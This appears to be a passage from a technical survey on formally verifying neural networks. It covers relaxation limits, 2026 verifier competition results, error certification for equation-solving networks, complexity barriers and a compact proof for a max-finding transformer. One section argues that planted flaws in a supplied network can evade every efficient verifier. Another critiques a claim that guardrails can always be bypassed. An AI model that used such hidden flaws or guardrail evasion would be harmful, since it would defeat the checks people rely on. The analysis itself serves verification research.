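Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, such as −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point belongs to a different class from its neighbours. An ideal classifier changes its answer at −1 and 1. The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1 does this, because it equals |x| − 1, which is negative only between −1 and 1. But for x between −0.9 and 0.9, interval propagation bounds the output between −1 and 0.8, so it cannot prove that the output is negative, although the true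 output never exceeds −0.1. Mirman and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, interval propagation fails to prove the correct class on some interval inside one of the three regions.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. In their example, the points 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating classes, and an interval proof is required only within a distance α of each point, where α is at most 1. If 2/α is rounded up, no such network can meet this requirement for 2/α + 5 or more points, which is nine points when α = ½. A later version of the paper, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), traces the problem to non-invertible functions such as |x|, for which intervals can't be exact everywhere.

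These theorems apply to a single interval pass over each region. They don't rule out splitting the region or accepting approximate answers. The intervals for |x| − 1 are exact on [−0.9, 0] and [0, 0.9] separately. Mirman and colleagues also cite an earlier universal approximation theorem for networks that can be analysed with intervals, so an error bound above zero is still possible if someone can find a suitable network.

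The triangle does better on the same example. On [−1, 1] it bounds |x| above by (1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, the true maximum. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, there is a network that computes it and for which the triangle gives exact bounds. Relaxations that bound several units jointly can do the same for all piecewise linear functions of one input, convex or not.

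Functions of two inputs are harder to bound. The tidy maximum network from the previous section computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂ for inputs between 0 and 10, so its output never exceeds 10. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 20, and the triangle relaxation gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 5, which reaches 15. This kind of loss is known as the single-neuron convex barrier, because the relaxation treats each unit separately.

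*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that convex relaxations remain incomplete even when they bound units jointly, however much computation they use. For example, suppose the first layer computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and the rest of the network computes a − max(0, a − b). The output is the smaller of a and b, which is always 0 because at least one of them is 0. But the smallest convex set that contains all the pairs (a, b) also contains (½, ½), where the output would be ½. A method that passes only a convex set from the first layer to the next therefore can't prove an upper bound below ½, even if it uses the smallest such set.

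The same paper shows that completeness can be restored by rewriting the network in an equivalent form or by partitioning the inputs into convex pieces. In the example, splitting at x = 0 makes both cases exact. The barrier therefore limits relaxations that run once on a fixed network, and branch and bound overcomes it by checking more cases.

#### Attention and long sequences

Networks that process text are harder to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that attention multiplies varying numbers by each other, not just by constant weights, and then applies the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions. These steps are not linear even when the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, so they still need a relaxation.

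*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested verifiers on single attention layers of GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights. CROWN did better than intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2. In one test with input changes of up to 0.001, CROWN settled 0.2% of 480 queries, while a method that uses a richer kind of enclosing set settled 47.9%.

A richer set helps some networks more than others. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studied models that read a text word by word and update an internal state. A richer set changed how the bounds behaved over long texts in models with gates, which control how much of the state survives each step. In models where intervals are exact from one step to the next, it only tightened the bounds by a constant factor. The best relaxation therefore depends on the architecture, and no theorem here identifies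 one that is best for all networks.

### Where verifiers stood in 2026

An annual competition gives the best overview of what verifiers can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation, optimised slopes and branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The second-placed tool, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

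Ladner and colleagues also entered a deliberately simple tool, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. The comparison with other tools isn't exact because this one ran without a graphics processor, but it suggests that counterexamples are often easy to find and that most of the other tools' sophistication goes into finding proofs.

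The table shows how the winner did on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 |
| Database and video-streaming predictors | 33,000 to 37 million | Bounded prediction error; larger input gives larger output | 194 of 194 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output within a margin of a linear formula | 60 of 60 |
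| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions over the whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Small image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small changes | 123 of 200 |

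The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The winner had no difficulty with the classifier with 138 million weights, but failed in nearly two out of five cases on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The number of unstable units in the region and the kind of operation in the network matter more. The choice of problems also matters, because the transformer set excludes every problem that a basic version of CROWN could prove easily.

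They also removed the problems with known counterexamples, which makes it hard to detect a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That may be a real advance, but the set isn't designed to reveal unsound answers, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

Another set contains 60 robustness problems for six image classifiers that were trained to make proofs easier. The set emphasizes the hardest cases, and the winner settled 38 of the 60. In a larger run of 60,000 problems on the same classifiers, it failed to finish 5% within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

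Most of the competition's properties are local, and robustness is the most common. But two of the sets include properties that bound a network's error against a specified function. One set covers learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a record is stored in a database. The prediction must stay within a stated range for every input in a given interval. The other covers a taxiing controller, which must match a linear formula within a margin on the region where the formula applies. These networks have few inputs or cover narrow regions, and someone could write the right answer as a table or a formula.

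#### Larger networks

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. CROWN has to store both the weights and the coefficients of its lines, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard programs keep all of these on one graphics processor. They divided the weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. Dividing the coefficients as well halved the memory but loosened the bounds in deeper networks. During branch and bound, the slopes α for individual units took up the most memory, and neither method solves that. These savings let verifiers handle somewhat larger networks but don't reduce the number of cases.

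For language models, the proofs so far concern parts of the network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to interpret it. They used a verifier to bound the difference between a part and its substitute for every internal state in a region around a given sentence. That region should cover rewordings with synonyms. This is equivalence within ε, proved one layer at a time.

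For one early layer of GPT-2, the proved difference averaged less than 1 in each coordinate. This is not negligible, because rewording the sentence changed the model's own internal state by similar amounts. The proved difference was larger in later layers, where direct searches for bad inputs also found large differences, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase. Retraining one substitute with the verifier in mind reduced the proved difference by about 90%. Ladner and Althoff had to construct a separate region for each layer because verifiers can't yet carry a set of sentences through the whole model.

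### Networks that solve differential equations

The proofs most similar to those for the sine function concern physics-informed neural networks. Such a network takes a time or position as input and approximates the solution of a differential equation at that point. Its training loss is the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation, measured at a set of sample points. The equation and its starting conditions are the specification.

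A small residual at the sample points does not by itself bound a network's error between them. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, give a counterexample with the trivial equation u(x) = 0 on [0, 1]. A function can be 0 at n evenly spaced points and 1 nearly everywhere between them, so its training error is 0 and its worst-case error is 1, however large n is. They prove that a limit on the function's steepness excludes such cases. With that limit, the networks converge to the true solution if their training error tends to zero as the sample points fill the domain.

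Convergence is a statement about a sequence of networks. To get an error bound for one particular network, a proof needs two further steps.

The first is to bound the residual on the whole domain. The residual contains derivatives of the network, such as its rate of change over time, so a verifier has to bound those as well as the output. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) does this with a version of CROWN called ∂-CROWN.

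The remaining step is to turn the residual bound into a bound on the distance from the true solution. Take the equation u′ = −u with u(0) = 1, whose solution is e^(−t). Suppose that a network v has v(0) = 1 and that a verifier has proved |v′ + v| ≤ r at all times. The difference d = v − u then satisfies d′ = −d + ρ, where ρ is the residual and never exceeds r in size. Multiplying by eᵗ and integrating gives

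|d(t)| ≤ r·(1 − e^(−t)) < r.

A residual of at most 0.001 therefore proves that the error is below 0.001 at every time the verifier covered. The proof doesn't use the formula for the solution or depend on what any unit of the network does.

For u′ = u, the same argument gives an error bound of r·(eᵗ − 1), so a residual of 0.001 allows an error of about 22 by t = 10. The relative error is still small, because the solution has grown to about 22,000 by then. But a general theorem that used only the steepness of the right-hand side would also give a bound of 22 for u′ = −u, whose solution has shrunk to less than 0.0001. A useful bound has to account for how the particular equation amplifies or damps errors.

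Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derived bounds on a network's error that can be computed without the true solution, and applied them to four equations, including the heat equation and the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, covered most linear ordinary differential equations, some nonlinear ones, and first-order linear equations in several variables. Mukherjee and colleagues used verification tools to bound how far a network is from satisfying the equation, the boundary values and the starting values, then combined these into a bound on the solution error, which held in their examples.

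These results show that some trained networks can be proved to compute an exactly specified function within error bounds that hold over the whole domain, without anyone interpreting the weights. It helps that the inputs are usually just time and up to three position coordinates, so splitting the domain is practical. Other exactly specified tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, usually involve many more inputs. It helps even more that the network can be checked against the equation at every point, and that mathematicians already understand how errors in the equation spread.

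Even for differential equations, this method can require a very small residual. Guaranteeing an absolute error of 0.001 for u′ = u at t = 10 requires a residual below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ throughout, and at t = 20 the residual must be below about 2 × 10⁻¹².

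## What the hardness theorems rule out

In branch and bound, each additional unstable unit can double the number of cases. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, gives strong reasons to think that no method can avoid this doubling for every network, although better methods have been found for other problems that once seemed to need exhaustive search. For some kinds of network, it also proves that no method works every time, however slow it is. People often draw conclusions from these theorems that don't follow.

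### Solutions that are easy to check

An instance of 3-SAT is a list of requirements on true-or-false variables, each of a form like "a or b or not c". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false meets all of them. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, but a computer can check any one of them almost instantly.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a yes answer always has a short certificate (in this case, the assignment) that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. coNP is the class of questions for which a no answer always has such a certificate. For example, "does every assignment break some requirement?" is in coNP, because one assignment that meets all the requirements shows that the answer is no.

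A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a program can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, or in symbols that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions a program can answer quickly without a certificate.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete when linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, with the counterexample serving as the certificate. To prove that a property is true, a verifier must establish that no counterexample exists, and deciding this is therefore coNP-complete.

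### Turning a formula into a network

A translation from 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the requirement "a or b or not c", the network has a unit that computes

max(0, c − a − b).

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 when the assignment breaks the requirement (a = b = 0 and c = 1) and 0 otherwise. Every other requirement has a similar unit, which computes 1 minus the sum of its three terms, or 0 if that is negative.

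Fractional inputs would spoil this, because setting every variable to ½ makes all of these units output 0. So each variable x also contributes

x − max(0, 2x − 1),

which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

Let F be the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is 0 at any assignment that meets every requirement. If no such assignment exists, then rounding any inputs to 0 or 1 gives values that break some requirement. Suppose the rounding moves that requirement's three variables by r₁, r₂ and r₃. At the original inputs, that requirement's unit outputs at least 1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃, and the distance terms for the same variables add r₁ + r₂ + r₃. So F is at least 1 everywhere in this case.

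One more unit produces the output

g = 1 − max(0, 1 − F).

The network's output g equals 1 at every allowed input if the formula has no solution, and equals 0 at any solution if it has one. If the specification is the constant function 1, a method that could quickly prove or refute an error bound of 0.9 for every network of this kind would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Allowing an error as large as 0.9 doesn't make the problem easier, because the network either matches the specification exactly or is off by 1 at some input.

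Random tests do not help either. If the formula has 100 variables and a single solution, g differs from 1 on less than 1/100! (about 10⁻¹⁵⁸) of the domain.

The constant function 1 is a trivial network, so the example also shows that refuting that two networks are equivalent within ε is NP-hard. Teuber and colleagues proved this differently, by comparing a network with a copy that has linear constraints built into it. The two differ by ε or more exactly when some input satisfies the constraints.

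For smooth activation functions such as tanh, it is not known whether any algorithm can decide exact properties, so researchers usually allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must report a problem if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must report none if all outputs stay more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that this easier task is still NP-complete for networks with at most six units per layer, for nearly every activation function in use.

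### Few inputs

The networks that solve differential equations have only a few inputs, so one might hope that verification is easy whenever the number of inputs is small. Parameterised complexity makes this hope precise. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d if some method solves it in time

f(d)·nᶜ,

where n is the size of the network, f can be any function, and the power c does not depend on d.

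Checking every linear region of a network doesn't meet this standard. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units can have about nᵈ regions, or 10³⁰ for ten inputs and 1,000 units. Doubling the number of units multiplies that by 1,024. A fixed-parameter method does exist for deciding whether such a network ever gives the same output for two different inputs. It takes about (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a power of n. If that power is 1, the same example takes about 3 × 10¹³ steps, and doubling the number of units doubles the steps.

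Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give strong evidence that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable. They prove that deciding whether the output of a network with one hidden layer is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. W[1] is the first in a series of classes whose hardest problems are probably not fixed-parameter tractable, and each extra layer makes the question hard for the next class in the series. Approximating the largest output within any constant factor is equally hard.

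Verification can be hard even for a network with one input if the network is deep. The function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Each time the function is applied to its own output, the number of straight pieces doubles, so 20 layers of two units each give 2²⁰ pieces, about a million. Froese and colleagues prove that for networks with one input and unlimited depth, it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive. So having only one input doesn't guarantee that a network approximating the sine is easy to verify.

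The same paper states that checking every region is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some c above zero. The revised version of the paper is dated 3 September 2026. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

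2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))),

in which the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation appeared within a month.

The argument that checking every region is optimal has lost its premise, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). That doesn't give anyone a faster verifier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The W[1]-hardness proofs don't use ETH and still stand, although ETH was one reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems aren't fixed-parameter tractable.

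### Networks that run repeatedly

Bollig proved that an algorithm can decide whether an ordinary ReLU network has any given linear property. No such algorithm exists for networks that can run for an unlimited number of steps or read texts of unlimited length.

Bournez and colleagues prove that a network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of 0s and 1s, if the network runs repeatedly on its own last output. Verifying a controller that steers a vehicle step by step involves the same kind of repetition.

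Their construction stores a whole tape in one number. It replaces each 0 with the digit 1 and each 1 with the digit 3, then reads the digits as a fraction in base 4. For example, the tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. If the first symbol is 0 the number is at most ½, and if it is 1 the number is at least ¾. Two ReLU units are enough to read that symbol:

u = max(0, 4x − 2) − max(0, 4x − 3).

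The formula 4x − 2u − 1 then removes the symbol u from the tape. For x = 31/64, u is 0 and the remaining tape is 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4, which represents the symbols 1, 1.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode a tape, but a verifier has to consider them too. The network therefore uses its fourth coordinate to record whether it has ever read an invalid digit. With this safeguard, deciding whether the network can reach a given region is as hard as deciding what a Turing machine will do. The difficulty depends on the number of steps allowed:

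- If the limit is comparable to the size of the network's description, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is a number in ordinary digits, 20 digits allow nearly 10²⁰ steps, and the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that the certificates can be exponentially long.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program gives the right answer for every network.

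The construction relies on numbers with unlimited digits. A double-precision number holds only about 26 base-4 digits, so on a real computer the network has finitely many states, and a program could in principle check them all.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found a similar pattern for transformer encoders, which are attention networks that read a whole text and give one answer. They ask whether there is any text that a given encoder accepts. For idealised encoders this is undecidable, even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, or if every value has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. With a fixed number of bits but no length limit, the problem is still NEXP-hard in general. They point out that their undecidability theorem does not rule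 out incomplete methods, and that the existing verification methods for transformers were all incomplete.

### True properties without short proofs

A slow search for a proof is less of a problem if it eventually produces a short one, because everyone else can then check it quickly. The coNP result makes it unlikely that a short proof always exists.

If NP and coNP are different, as most researchers believe, then every proof system lacks short, quickly checkable proofs for some true properties of ReLU networks. Deciding whether a network satisfies a given property on every input is coNP-complete. If some proof system had such a proof for every true property, this problem would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

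In the 3-SAT example, a proof that g always equals 1 is also a proof that the formula has no solution, and some unsatisfiable formulas probably have no short proof of that. Interpretability can't remove this obstacle, since we already understand the purpose of every unit in the network. Neither can an AI system that is better at finding proofs.

When a network is applied repeatedly and the step limit T is written in ordinary digits, some true statements of the form "this network never reaches the forbidden region within T steps" have no short proof in any proof system. This result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, because mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than NP.

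These results concern how proof length grows across an infinite family of networks. They don't rule out a short proof for any particular network, since a proof system could include that network's error bound as an axiom. The standard for a short proof is also loose, because it depends only on how the length grows. A proof whose length grows as n⁵⁰ counts as short, although nobody could write it down. Growth of 2^(n/10,000) counts as long, even though the proof could be manageable for a network of 100,000 units.

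### From the worst case to trained networks

Some authors draw much stronger conclusions. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that a safety-critical AI system is "a logical impossibility" because of several barriers, including computational ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) calls verifying even an unchanging general AI a "structural impossibility", partly because of Rice's theorem.

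Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Returns the sine of its input to within 10⁻¹⁰" is such a property. Even so, Harrison proved comparable error bounds for Intel's sine routine.

The two facts are compatible because, although every verifier fails on some program, that program may differ from one verifier to another. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states the limit correctly. A rulebook that misses some safe programs can still certify the one that somebody wants to use.

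*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence* also uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue against the verifiability of systems on finite hardware. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every logical formula, whether the formula is true in some finite structure, but it allows structures of any finite size. Once the size has a limit, a program can try every structure, just as it can try every input to a particular network on a particular computer. That takes about 17 million runs for the small attention-based network with 64⁴ inputs. For an image with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey, it takes about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, so the obstacle is the amount of computation, not undecidability.

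The existence of verified software doesn't show that trained networks are easy to verify. Programmers who want a proof can rewrite any step that makes it difficult, but training doesn't normally favor networks that are easy to verify.

There is some direct evidence that trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Teuber and colleagues split the input domain into pieces on which the networks are linear, and they agree with earlier researchers that the number of pieces usually grows far more slowly than in the worst case. The best tool in the 2026 verification competition settled most of its problems, although none of them required a proof that a large language model computes a specified function. A network built from a 3-SAT formula contains one unit for each logical requirement, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce that structure. But no theorem shows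 that trained networks are easier in general, and the competition's small vision transformers were difficult even for the best tool.

Other hard problems also have both easy and hard cases. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. People design codes to be hard to break, and someone could likewise design a network to be hard to verify.

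### Flaws that no efficient test can find

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that expands a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a longer string, say 512 bits. It is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from random bits. Much of modern encryption depends on secure generators.

Suppose a supplier picks a 512-bit string y and writes the statement "some 256-bit seed makes the generator output y" as a 3-SAT formula, with extra variables for the generator's intermediate steps. The supplier turns the formula into a network g as before. If y came from the generator, the formula has a solution and g is wrong by 1 at some input. If y is random, the chance that any seed produces it is at most 2²⁵⁶/2⁵¹² = 2⁻²⁵⁶, so g is almost certainly 1 everywhere. An efficient test that distinguished the flawed networks from the correct ones would break the generator, even if the test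 examined every weight.

This is stronger than an ordinary hardness result because it covers typical networks of this kind, not only the worst ones. A sound verifier never certifies a flawed network, so if it certified a sizable fraction of the correct ones, its answers would distinguish the two groups. Every efficient, sound verifier must therefore leave nearly all the correct networks in this family uncertified.

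The argument matters most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust. If secure generators exist, no general-purpose verifier can be both efficient and certain to detect a planted flaw. The recipient can still ask for a proof along with the network, or accept only architectures that are easier to verify. The argument gives no reason to expect such a flaw in an honestly trained network.

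### The NIST proof

NIST, the US standards agency, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists had extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. According to the announcement, for any finite set of guardrails, there will always be a prompt that gets past them. Guardrails are the filters and rules meant to stop an AI system from responding to forbidden requests.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the proof. It concerns a forbidden prompt x and the statement

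"every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n".

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them. Suppose that a proof checker accepted a proof of the statement for some x. A program containing only the number n and a fixed search routine could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and output the x it was about. If n is a billion and the routine takes 10,000 bits, the program takes about 10,030 bits. It would output x while being far shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement. So a sound checker never accepts a proof of the statement, even for prompts where it is true.

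The argument is a version of a 1974 result by Gregory Chaitin. But the statement that can't be proved is about the length of the programs that output x, and the proof never connects that to whether x is harmful. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but a one-line filter enforces the policy perfectly. Vassilev's search program itself depends on such a filter, because it has to pick out exactly the forbidden prompts to go through them.

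Vassilev adds a version for prompts of limited length, since real systems can read only so much text. In that case a table could in principle list every forbidden prompt, though it would be far too large to build.

NIST's conclusion may still be true. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request in ordinary language, and Vassilev cites research in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. Their success is a good reason to follow NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails. The proof does not strengthen the case for that advice, nor does it limit what anyone can prove about a network with an exact specification.

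### Assumptions that could still fall

Most of the limits on ReLU networks depend on conjectures, and one of those conjectures has already turned out to be false.

| Limit | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast verifier settles every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Unproved |
| Some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof | NP ≠ coNP | Unproved |
| Verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs | W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable | Unproved |
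| Checking every linear region is essentially optimal | ETH | False |
| No efficient test finds every planted flaw | Secure pseudorandom generators exist | Unproved |
| No verifier settles every repeated network or idealised transformer | None, but the model allows unlimited steps or text | Proved |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted two other widely believed hardness conjectures in October 2026, the same month ETH was refuted. One was about how fast an algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about how fast it can find the shortest paths between all points in a network of roads or links. The improvements were tiny. For the first problem, the time now grows as n^1.9992 instead of n².

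P ≠ NP has better support than those two conjectures had. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an explanation from two years earlier: a fast algorithm for satisfiability would make every problem in NP easy, which is hard to believe, but there is no comparable theorem for the three-number problem (3SUM). The refutation of ETH is also compatible with P ≠ NP, because the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

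Nobody has published a proof of P ≠ NP. The question has been open since 1971, and three theorems rule out whole families of proof techniques (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a long-recognised "warmup" for P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns calculations made up of additions and multiplications, and proving it doesn't settle any of the unproved assumptions in the table.

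NP ≠ coNP and the existence of secure generators each imply P ≠ NP, but either could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. Cryptographers can also lose confidence in particular codes without losing it in secure generators generally. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, Anthropic said in December 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. A flaw in one design would defeat the planted-flaw argument only for networks built from that design.

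## A proof built from understanding: a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The hardness theorems leave open whether a particular trained network has a short proof, but they don't help find one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to construct a compact proof, which takes much less computation to check than running the network on every input. They looked for the lemmas by working out what a trained network's weights do.

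Gross, a developer of the Coq proof assistant, came to this work from software verification, where he had helped verify encryption code for secure websites (Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*).

The task is to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can measure the network's true accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 17 million). That accuracy can then be compared with the lower bound each shorter proof gives.

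### One theorem for every network of the same shape

Each proof in the study rests on a theorem of the form

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every network M with this architecture.

C is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. Someone proves the inequality once, on paper. If C then returns 0.95 for a network, that network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The full proof consists of the paper argument and a record of running C. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

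The program C can return 0 without using the weights, which gives a very short proof of a vacuous bound. It can also run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy. Understanding the network should make it possible to write a program that gives a bound close to the exact accuracy while using nearly as little compute as returning 0.

Because the inequality has to hold even for networks that work in a completely different way, an interpretation of the weights guides the choice of C but is never a premise of the proof. If the interpretation is wrong, C returns a low number, and the bound is still true but useless. The pen-and-paper proof can also be reused for other networks. Gross and colleagues studied one network closely, then ran the same programs on it and on 150 others they had trained from different random starting points.

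### What the weights do

Each network has a single attention layer and 8,320 weights. It produces 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and its output is the answer with the highest score. The 151 networks were trained on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, but on average they give the right answer for 99.92% of the full set.

The four numbers affect the scores by two routes. The attention layer adds up each number's contribution to the scores, weighted by how much attention its position gets. The last number also contributes directly, bypassing the attention layer. Because the model has only one layer, its parameters can be multiplied out into five tables: one for how much attention each number gets, one for what it adds to each score when it gets attention, one for the direct route, and two small ones for the effects of position.

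The attention table gives larger numbers much more weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of what the last number is. The second table copies the numbers that get attention to the output. For all but the smallest six or seven numbers, a number that gets attention raises its own score more than any other number's, by an average of about 22 points. The exceptions hardly matter, because all four numbers are below 7 in only one input out of 7,000. Position and the direct route have small effects.

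For the input 12, 50, 47, 3, the number 50 gets about 98% of the attention, and its score comes out highest. The input 49, 50, 49, 49 is much harder. The 50 gets only 53% of the attention, and the three 49s share the rest. With the average figures above, 50 leads 49 by about 1.5 points. The direct table is a minor part of the network, but a typical entry in it is about 2.5 points, so it could change the answer.

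### From 17 million inputs to 180,000 cases

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, and its bound is the exact accuracy.

The next proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Choose a wrong answer, and let v be the number of points by which a given number favours that answer over the right one when it gets all the attention. Let p be the number's weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Then the attention layer gives the wrong answer a lead of

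(sum of p·v over the four positions) / (sum of p over the four positions).

Take the input 20, 35, 50, 10, and let N and D be what the 50 and the 10 add to the top and bottom of this fraction. Leaving out the effects of position, the lead is

(N + p₂₀v₂₀ + p₃₅v₃₅) / (D + p₂₀ + p₃₅).

For the input 20, 20, 50, 10 it is (N + 2p₂₀v₂₀)/(D + 2p₂₀), and for 35, 35, 50, 10 it is (N + 2p₃₅v₃₅)/(D + 2p₃₅). Adding the numerators and the denominators of these two fractions gives twice the numerator and twice the denominator of the first. If the denominators are positive, a fraction made this way lies between the two it came from. The direct route adds the same amount for all three inputs, because they all end in 10. So if the network is right on both inputs with a repeated number, it is also right on the mixed one.

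The numbers' positions complicate the argument, but Gross and colleagues proved that the worst order always keeps equal numbers together in a certain sense, so they only have to check two orders. They then add the largest effect that position could have on the scores.

The program therefore only needs to check the roughly 180,000 cases in which the input contains the maximum, the last number and at most one other value. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last number is 10 and the other two numbers are both below 50. If the check succeeds for 48 of the 50 possible smaller values, the network is right whenever both of the other numbers come from those 48. The 50 can be in any of the first three positions, so this covers 48² × 3 = 6,912 of the 7,500 inputs. The program counts the remaining 588 as wrong, although the network may well get them right.

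This is called the cubic proof because the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves that average accuracy is at least 95.3%. It also identifies a set of inputs on which the network provably returns the exact maximum, so it gives a worst-case guarantee for those inputs as well as a bound on average accuracy.

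The saving in computation is far greater for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on variants of the task, including lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Assuming the worst about everything else

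To shorten the proof further, C can't go through every combination of three values. It can then no longer calculate exactly how all the parts of the network interact, so it needs another way to handle the parts it skips.

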